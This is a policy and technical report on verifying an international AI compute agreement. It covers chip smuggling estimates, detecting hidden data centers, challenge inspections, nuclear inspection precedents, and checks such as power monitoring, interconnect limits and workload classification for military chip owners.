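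The draft treaty would increase this exposure by bringing chips together in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this because concentrated chips are easier to disable, and their enforcement measures include disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. If a state began a prohibited training run, others could stop it by attacking a few buildings. A defence ministry would see the same buildings as a weakness in any war, including one unrelated to AI.

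The nuclear bases that Baker cites as a precedent are only a partial answer, because some nuclear weapons can leave their bases. Baker notes that START let either side suspend nearly all verification in a crisis while it dispersed its forces to protect them. Moving a data center would take much longer. The servers for 20,000 H100s weigh about 325 tonnes, not counting their cooling and power equipment.

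Copying START's dispersal clause would also be dangerous. If a state could suspend checks for two days, 10,000 H100s would have more than enough time to exceed 10^24 operations. The draft treaty already lets a state move chips in an emergency and report it later, and negotiators could add that the chips must stay off until inspectors have located them again. This rule would protect the chips, but the army couldn't use them during the crisis.

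The risk a declaration adds depends on what rivals already know. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs about 26 MW of power, so a capable intelligence service has probably already found it. The register would reveal far more about a cluster of 500 chips in an ordinary building. For small sites, a state could declare a combined total or submit the locations under seal instead of disclosing them openly, although rivals would still learn the total.

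Armed forces could also reduce the damage from any single attack. A finished model is easy to copy, so an army could keep copies at several declared sites and keep running the model if it lost a site. It could also spread 60,000 chips over twelve sites instead of three, which would put 5,000 chips at each site instead of 20,000 but give inspectors four times as many sites to visit.

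## Finding undeclared chip stockpiles

A government that fears attacks on its declared sites has one more reason to leave some chips off the register. The number it could hide depends on how many chips have already dropped out of trade records and how small a data center must be to escape detection by outsiders.

### Chips missing from the trade records

The best evidence on missing chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

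For the export side of its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that left legal supply chains. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly nine-tenths of that capacity comes from two cases, the Super Micro indictment and an investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, so Epoch AI gave them less than full weight. It then scaled up the result, assuming that outsiders had noticed about 25 percent of the smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

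The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that the allegations cover. If all the allegations were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Its model allows for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export end. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

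*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes, one through shell companies that re-export small orders and one through cloud companies that act as fronts and buy in bulk. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warn that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

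Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for the same year, and ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These figures are fairly close, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, so all three estimates could share some of the same errors.

None of these sources shows how many smuggled chips the Chinese state holds. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. That is very few chips, but a secret military program would probably keep its purchases out of the government records that C4ADS searched.

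### Why smuggling weakens the opening balance

Smuggled chips often appear in trade records under the wrong country, so China's expected total would be too low. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, China could leave 660,000 H100-equivalents off its register and the register would still match that total.

The gap would instead appear in the accounts of the countries the chips passed through. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The records do not show where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China. Inspectors looking for one country's hidden chips should still check its trading partners' accounts, which requires those partners to join the agreement or at least cooperate.

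Smuggling also makes the first balance much less precise. By the rule of thumb for normally distributed errors, inspectors can reliably detect a hidden stock only if it is at least as large as the width of the 90 percent interval. Epoch AI's interval is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or roughly two-thirds of China's estimated total, though the rule is only approximate because the interval is lopsided. Smuggling adds far more uncertainty than China's domestic production and legal imports, whose combined range was about 570,000 wide.

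Owners of smuggled chips may also hesitate to declare them, because serial numbers could lead American prosecutors to their suppliers. The United States could encourage them with an amnesty, promising not to use register entries as evidence of past export offences if owners declare the chips by the first deadline. It would lose some prosecutions, but inspectors would learn where more of the chips are.

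### What satellites and power records can find

Chips in storage cannot train anything. Once someone installs them in a data center, they need electricity and cooling, which outsiders may be able to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs weaken as sites get smaller.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but cooling them requires equipment usually found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building therefore stands out in satellite images.

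| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centers of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual for the size of the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to that of hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state conceals its chips, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Unusual locations probably add little to the risk. For example, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge undersea sites a comparatively unlikely hiding place in *Could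 Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that level. Four misses are weak evidence that small sites can't be detected, because a program that could recognise half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The four sites drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true detection limit could be nearer 4,000 chips than 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

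False alarms matter too. If a country has a million commercial buildings and a program wrongly flags one in 1,000, analysts will have to rule out 1,000 buildings by other means.

Power records could shorten that list, because a data center draws almost constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Analysts would also need records from the power companies, and a suspected state could withhold or alter them. Satellites need no permission, so they are the natural starting point for other governments. Aircraft could take sharper pictures, but a state can close its airspace. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor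 AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

### Could several methods together close the gap?

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful than Koopmanschap and Barten, and believe that the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient to prevent the development of superintelligence if states implemented it today. To find existing chips, they would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies combine sales records, mandatory reports, public information, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten mostly assess each method separately, so the two groups disagree partly about how much combining the methods helps.

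Suppose three methods each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a particular site. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 78 percent. But deliberate secrecy makes them less independent. A single security service might vet the site's staff, control the power records and keep the purchase orders secret, so that all three methods fail together.

Dividing a hidden stockpile among many small sites protects a state less than the low chance of discovery at each site suggests. If a state kept 1,000 chips at each of 100 sites, and each site had a 3 percent chance of discovery, verifiers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site. This assumes that the chances are independent, which is more likely if the sites have different staff and suppliers. Finding one site would leave the other 99,000 chips missing, but it would prove that the register was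 false and justify a wider search.

The hopeful view depends on missing very few sites, because 1,000 undetected H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on deterrence, which they call core to the agreement's effectiveness. Article XII of the draft would let states respond to credible evidence of a prohibited project with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The threat of those responses could make a moderate chance of detection enough to deter a government from hiding chips, but it would also make mistaken accusations more dangerous.

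### The hidden chips in Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which imagines how states might cope with some hidden chips. Under its recommended Plan A, the United States and China would bring almost all AI chips into monitored data centers and then develop AI together at a controlled pace, delaying superintelligence until 2040.

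In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the team estimates the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and sales records should lead to the rest. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centers that states could declare. States can declare these sites more easily than outsiders can find them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public researchers have so far tied only 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity to specific data centers, although that effort covered only large sites.

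One author of the scenario has said that the secret Chinese project in one of its branches has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The 1.5 percent of chips that tracking fails to find is probably a share of each country's own stock, as Alexander's account suggests, since 1.5 percent of the world's stock would be 3 million. If 500,000 is 1.5 percent of China's stock, China has about 33 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of the world total.

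The 98.5 percent tracking rate looks less impressive given the growth in chip numbers. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents today, counting smuggled chips, so inspectors could miss only 30,000 and would have to find nearly all the smuggled ones. In a future stock of 33 million, they could miss three-quarters of the 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate and still reach 98.5 percent. The hidden chips would be a smaller share of the total but could do just as much computing.

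Plan A tolerates a hidden project on the expectation that it would progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The argument rests mainly on computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, and the secret team would have only 0.5 percent as much computing power for research as everyone else. One reader objected that the pause begins about a year before companies would have built superintelligence, and that Plan A makes research public, so the secret team would learn of new algorithms as they appeared. The Plan A project replied that the plan deliberately gets most of its progress from more chips, which leaves fewer new algorithms for the secret team to copy.

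For a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence required one more year of research on 100 million H100-equivalents. A team with 500,000 would need 200 years to do equivalent work if algorithms did not improve, about 11 years if they became 1.5 times as efficient every year, and about five years at the historical rate of threefold improvement a year. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore plausible only if the agreement also slows research on algorithms considerably.

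*Additional Research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a current best guess. It says that team members had different intuitions and that further work could improve the analysis significantly. The author who gave the 500,000 figure is very confident that, by 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks on AI would have ruled out a covert project. The author is less sure about detection without that technology, but still thinks other states would very likely detect a project of that size.

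Hidden chips would matter more under a training halt than under Plan A. A secret project falls further behind under Plan A because the declared projects keep growing, whereas a halt keeps them below a fixed limit. With 500,000 H100s, a secret project could reach even 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days. Exceeding the limit would not by itself produce superintelligence, but the secret project could train a much more capable model than its rivals were allowed to.

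### Stockpiling before an agreement starts

Once inspectors track every new chip, a hidden stockpile can come only from chips made before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to matter mainly when a state joins. Governments also have an incentive to stockpile during negotiations, before tracking begins. Even a government that intends to comply may do this because it distrusts its rival or expects the agreement to collapse, so a surge in purchases would not prove that it planned to cheat.

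Buyers can place very large orders while sales remain legal. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes orders by three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth over $16 billion. If each H20 counts as 15 percent of an H100, these orders would equal about 200,000 H100s. Nothing suggests that the companies were buying for a secret state program, but a government could hide its own purchases in commercial orders of this size.

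A secret reserve could also be small compared with normal deliveries. Suppose a country receives a million H100-equivalents a year during two years of talks and diverts 3 percent. It would have 60,000 by the time it joined the agreement, and a balance with a 5 percent error could not reliably reveal so few.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by starting the count on a date before the talks began. Chipmakers and buyers would have to keep their delivery records from then on, and states would have to explain any large purchases made before they joined. CNAS proposes two export-control measures that would also help. The US government would require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip, and chip designers would add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. If these records existed before an agreement, inspectors would have much less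 to reconstruct.

A hidden stockpile is unlikely to stop being a problem on its own, even if chip tracking keeps it from growing. Some of its chips will eventually fail, but an old H100 still performs as many operations as a new one, and better algorithms could let the same chips train more capable models each year.

### Whistleblowers and other human sources

People who build or run a secret site know things that satellites may miss. Scher and Thiergart rate gathering intelligence from spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as highly feasible, and expect such methods to be ready in less than a year. They suggest looking for sources at AI developers, data centers and chip producers, so a secret program could be exposed by its suppliers' employees as well as its own.

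An undeclared site is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18 percent in the first year and 63 percent over five years. With 20 people, the chance over five years is about 10 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but careful vetting and fear could keep a whole team quiet. Small sites are harder to find this way too, because they need fewer staff.

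Rewards could make reports more likely. CNAS recommends paying people who report violations of chip export rules, following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Each receives 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, so their reports led to penalties of at least $7 billion.

Someone inside an intelligence agency could face prison or worse for revealing classified information, so money alone would not be enough to persuade them to report a stockpile. The inspectorate would need a secure way to receive reports, and other states would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An agreement could also require each state to make reporting to the inspectorate legal. But a government might pass such a law and still punish informants under another, so asylum would probably matter more.

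Human sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 Iraq war, a defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his account to argue for the invasion, but he had made it up. A report of a secret cluster should therefore lead to an inspection before anyone treats it as proof.

### Challenge inspections at defence sites

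In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a site at short notice because another party suspects a violation. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. They are especially important for defence sites, where outsiders may see a building with a large power supply but have no other way to find out what is inside.

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a procedure for handling suspicions of undeclared chips. The suspected state has five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the other state can ask for a challenge inspection. Under the sealed-list scheme, the suspected state could first open its entry for the suspected location and show whether it had declared a cluster there.

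The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an idea of how long an inspection might take to start. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site, a total of five days with the minimum notice. In that time, ten thousand H100s could perform several times 10^24 FLOP, or the host could begin to move them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee reports that smugglers have used advance notice of inspections to deceive inspectors.

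A chip agreement would need shorter deadlines, and inspectors should guard the exits from the moment they arrive. They should also look for equipment that is hard to remove in a few days, such as transformers, cooling pipes and network cabling. The host would have to explain the purpose of an empty hall with 10 MW of cooling, although the hall alone would not prove a violation.

At a defence site, inspectors mainly check whether the building contains a covered cluster missing from the register. The host can conceal weapons and screens, as in a routine visit, but it has to show every space that could hold a cluster. A search that finds nothing is useful to both sides. Suppose intelligence analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a site hides a cluster, and the inspection has a 90 percent chance of finding it if it is there. If inspectors find nothing, the probability falls to about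 4 percent.

States could misuse the right to request challenge inspections to spy on military bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council block a request by a three-quarters vote if members consider it frivolous or abusive. But governments have been too reluctant to use the procedure, and none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. Giving each side a small yearly quota of short-notice visits that require no accusation could solve both problems. The quota would limit spying, and states could request a visit without causing a diplomatic crisis.

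If a state still refused, the draft would let the Executive Council respond with extra monitoring, a demand to surrender chips, sanctions or a recommendation of protective actions under Article XII. The United States and China, the two states with the most chips, would both sit on that council, so it would find it hardest to act against them.

### How inspectors tested three nuclear declarations

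South Africa shows how inspectors can check an initial declaration when the state cooperates. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. Two years later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors had to determine whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium.

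Nuclear inspectors reconstructed the output of one country's enrichment plant from more than a decade of daily operating records. Their first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235 balance. They studied the records further, had the plant's leftover uranium measured more accurately and spoke to former staff. They eventually concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with what the country had declared. Chip inspectors could do similar work with invoices, maintenance logs and electricity bills, but only if the government was willing to hand them over.

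In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and found signs of repeated operations over several years. American satellite images also showed two undeclared places where North Korea might have stored nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

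The samples showed that the declaration was inconsistent, but not how much plutonium was missing. Chip inspectors could face the same difficulty. If a site's electricity use or its chips' internal logs did not match its declared history, they would know that something was wrong, but not whether the state had hidden 1,000 chips or 100,000. Punishment may not solve the problem either. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country finally left the treaty.

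After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons program. Within months, inspectors using intelligence from other states found trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraq admitted to several enrichment programs. In 1995 UN inspectors compared import records with Iraq's accounts and found about 17 tonnes of bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not explain. Iraq then admitted producing biological weapons agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected, and Iraq released a large quantity of hidden documents.

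But some of the other gaps existed because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991, with no inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. It could not later prove what it had destroyed, and American officials took the missing weapons as evidence of a hidden arsenal. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no such stockpiles. Scrapping AI chips without recording it could create the same doubt.

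## From counting chips to showing that they are not training

Even if inspectors find every hidden stockpile and a state's register is exactly right, the army could still be using its declared chips for a prohibited training run. A correct count only establishes the maximum amount of training the chips could do. How reassuring that is depends on the size of the stock and the training limit.

### What a known stock can train

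The ceiling on computation is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second, about 10^15 for an H100-equivalent, and by the time available.

| State stock (H100-equivalents) | Most operations in a year | Runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year | Runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | About 320 | None; the first takes 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 | About 3,200 | 3 |

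Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, an accurate count of 10,000 or 100,000 chips is almost no evidence of compliance. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, other states that count 10,000 chips know that a violation would take about three years, but if they count 100,000, it would take only four months.

A count is even weaker evidence that a state is not training existing models further. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models from before the agreement. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so nobody can stop people from using them, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications. Ten thousand chips would reach that limit in under three hours. An army would probably rather improve an existing model than start from nothing, so breaking this limit may be the most likely violation.

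### A cap with private use beneath it

Negotiators could also choose how much warning they want and use the same formula to calculate the largest stock of chips that could not be used to exceed the limit in that time. A state could then hold that many chips for its armed forces and intelligence services without any checks on their use.

| Training limit | Largest stock for one year's warning | Largest stock for three years' warning |
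|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 11 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 110 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 11,000 |

With a limit of 10^27, a cap of about 30,000 chips would allow a large military computing program, worth more than $900 million at the 2025 price. With a limit of 10^24, the armed forces could keep four ordinary servers private. These figures assume that chips run at half their rated speed, so a cautious negotiator might halve the caps.

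The cap would spare defence sites the most intrusive checks, because inspectors would only have to confirm that a hall held no more than its allowance and might not need to learn the exact number. Negotiators should subtract from the cap any hidden chips that the national accounts could miss. If that is 13,000 chips, as in the earlier example with a 0.2 percent error, a cap of 32,000 falls to 19,000.

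The allowance would work best if it applied to particular clusters instead of particular owners. Each state would name the clusters it wanted to keep private, up to a national total, and every other AI chip in the country would be subject to chip-use verification. A government would then gain nothing by moving chips between a ministry and a contractor.

### Where the cap fails

A separate allowance for each ministry would be useless because ministries could pool their chips. Five ministries with 30,000 chips each could reach 10^27 FLOP in 11 weeks, and methods for training across distant sites are improving. Ten allied states pooling 30,000 chips each would need about 39 days, so close allies might have to share one allowance.

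Rented chips are easier to deal with. An army at its cap could rent another 70,000 chips from a cloud company, but those chips would still face the same checks as the company's other customers. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish checks on who has access to computing power from checks on what they do with it. If a customer is secret, inspectors could rely on checks of what the chips are used for and leave the customer unnamed.

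Long training runs are a more serious problem because a cap only slows a state down. With 30,000 chips, a run would pass 10^27 FLOP after about 13 months, and engineers can save a half-finished model and continue later. The cap would have to be about 3,200 chips to rule out even one such run over ten years. A halt might last for decades, which would require an even lower cap.

Algorithmic progress would shrink the safe stock further. At the historical rate of threefold improvement a year, a cap of 32,000 would have to drop to about 10,600 after one year, 3,500 after two and 130 after five. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as almost two years of normal progress would.

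Limits on research could slow this decline, but private clusters would make those limits harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers submit the code for their training runs on monitored clusters, so that inspectors can look for new methods. Inspectors could not review code on a private cluster, and 30,000 chips are plenty for testing new algorithms. The cap therefore works best with a high training limit and a halt of a few years.

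### Keeping surplus chips switched off

A state with 100,000 military chips and a cap of 30,000 would have to account for the use of the other 70,000. The simplest way is to keep them switched off. Inspectors can disconnect the power, seal the breakers and check the seals later. At about 1 kW per chip, turning on all 70,000 would add about 70 MW to the site's demand, which a power meter would easily detect.

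Idle chips are harder to verify than disconnected ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that an idle Nvidia A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. Across 70,000 chips, that 33-watt difference adds up to 2.3 MW, enough to run about 2,300 H100s.

Rivals would learn little from sealed chips except the size of the reserve. The army would lose the use of expensive equipment, though it could break the seals in an emergency. Doing so would warn other states, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP they would have only about three hours' warning, too little time to respond.

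### Slower links between chips

An army that needs its chips to run existing models could accept slower links between the chips. During large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and then exchange the resulting updates. When the copies answer questions, which is called inference, they can work separately. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, training needs about 100 gigabytes per second between groups of chips, while inference needs about one megabyte per second, a hundred thousand times less.

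Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation needed the most bandwidth of the permitted uses, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second, so a limit of one megabyte per second still allowed it. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers exchange results only once every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still large enough for the monitor to detect.

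A state could compensate for slow links by training for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that reasonable limits would slow training about a hundredfold. At that rate, 100,000 chips would train as fast as 1,000 unrestricted chips, taking 32 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but 12 days to reach 10^24. The limits also do not stop training within a group of chips that keep fast links to one another. Seventy-two H100-equivalents in one such group would pass 10^24 FLOP in about five months.

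The prototype relied on software running on the chip owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to deceive. Physically slow cables would be better for a defence site because inspectors could check them without seeing any traffic, whereas a traffic log might show when the army was busiest. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit, so the site would need a separate, supervised route for loading models. One suggestion is to check models on a server that the inspectors trust, but an army might refuse to allow this for a secret model.

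### Recognising training from electrical signals

Workload classification uses external signals, such as electric current, to infer what kind of task a chip is performing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters.

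Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on software that had learned only from the other three. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent after they added a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update.

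Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and taught software to recognise only the declared work and flag everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a system with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals.

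This approach is poorly suited to secret sites. An alarm means only that a chip has done something undeclared, which could be codebreaking or a weather simulation. To avoid alarms, the army would have to declare every kind of work and perform it while inspectors recorded the current. The inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody trained a model during the recording, because Kimpson found that a small amount of training in the reference data could keep the monitor from detecting training, without any visible sign.

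A single power meter at the edge of the site would be less intrusive. Large training runs usually alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of recordings, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, disguised training needed about two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

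The detector has not yet been tested on measurements from a real training cluster. Some permitted inference has a rhythm similar to that of training, and the method does not cover training without a regular rhythm. It also cannot tell a small permitted training run from a large prohibited one.

### Rerunning declared work in a sealed facility

Inspectors could test a declaration more directly by repeating some of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten found this check in three of the eight proposals they compared. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes how the check might work between governments that don't trust each other or each other's chips.

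Devices on the network cables would record what enters and leaves the servers. The state would keep the records and give inspectors only their hashes, so that, as with the sealed site list, it could not alter the contents later without detection. Inspectors would later choose records at random. The state would load those records into a sealed on-site facility with no outside connection, where several computers from different sources would rerun the work and compare the results. Only an agreed fact would leave the facility, such as whether an approved model had produced the output. Confidential data would not leave the site, even in encrypted form.

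Cankaya argues that inspectors need this much detail because they would learn too little about covert development from the total number of training operations or the share of computing spent on training. The system should cost less than 10 percent of what the hardware it monitors costs, ideally less than 1 percent. It could use existing AI chips, but guards or cameras would have to watch who entered the data center and what equipment they touched.

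The design requires an intelligence agency to install devices that a rival has helped to build or check, and to store records of secret work that it might otherwise delete. If the safeguards failed, the rival could learn far more than from any power meter. The system is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to find its flaws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to record the traffic, but not whether the declared work complies with the rules.

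Rerunning a sample of the declared work can show that it took place, but the chips might also have done other work. Inspectors could compare the energy the site used with the energy its declared work should have needed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computing such a comparison could miss. With a power meter alone, the worst case was hidden computing equal to 116 percent of the site's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If inspectors could also rerun declared work, and the site accepted the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent.

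At a site with 100,000 chips, 5.9 percent is equivalent to 5,900 chips. They could perform 10^24 operations in two days but would need more than five years to perform 10^27. Even this demanding combination of checks could therefore miss training that exceeds a low limit.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Several of these checks depend on training looking different from inference. Reinforcement learning makes the difference much smaller. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference.

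Suppose an army uses a language model to plan thousands of simulated battles. Its officers may only read the plans. But if engineers later use the best plans to improve the model, the simulations become part of its training. The chips' activity during the simulations could look the same in both cases.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors would still have to measure it. If 90 percent of a run's operations went into generating the model's attempts at tasks, a monitor that counted only the updates to the model's weights would record a run of 10^24 FLOP as 10^23.

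*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication may barely slow reinforcement learning, and that nobody had demonstrated checks that were robust enough. Its author later became more optimistic that some of these checks could be developed quickly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also list reinforcement learning as an open problem for their method. Their tests did not include it, and neither did those of Gargiulo and Kulp or Kimpson.

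This uncertainty matters for a state with 30,000 private chips and 70,000 on slow links. If slow links cut the training speed of those 70,000 chips a hundredfold, the whole stock trains only as fast as 30,700 chips would and needs about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP. If reinforcement learning can use the slow chips at full efficiency, the state may need only four months.

Rerunning declared work handles this problem better because it checks which model produced an output. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, so its outputs should stop matching those of the approved version. Switching chips off prevents any kind of training.

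### What a defence owner might accept

Defence owners are likely to prefer checks that record nothing about their work, but those checks do not always provide the best evidence.

| Check | What a rival could learn | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Private use under a cap | An upper limit on the private stock | Simple arithmetic, but it depends on a complete count |
| Verified power-off | The size of the reserve | Relies on ordinary meters, breakers and seals |
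| Slow links | How the servers connect | Four-chip test by Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
| Power meter for the whole site | When the site is busy and perhaps whether it is training | Simulation by Kimpson and colleagues |
| Current sensors on chips | What kinds of work the site does | One-chip tests by Gargiulo and Kulp, and by Kimpson |
| Rerunning declared work | Only agreed facts, unless the safeguards fail | Working draft by Cankaya |

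Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, an army might accept a private allowance of chips, with the rest either switched off or on slow links. A power meter for the whole site also seems negotiable. Scher and colleagues note that START I required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Those data described how nuclear weapons performed, so a record of a computer hall's power use is arguably less sensitive.

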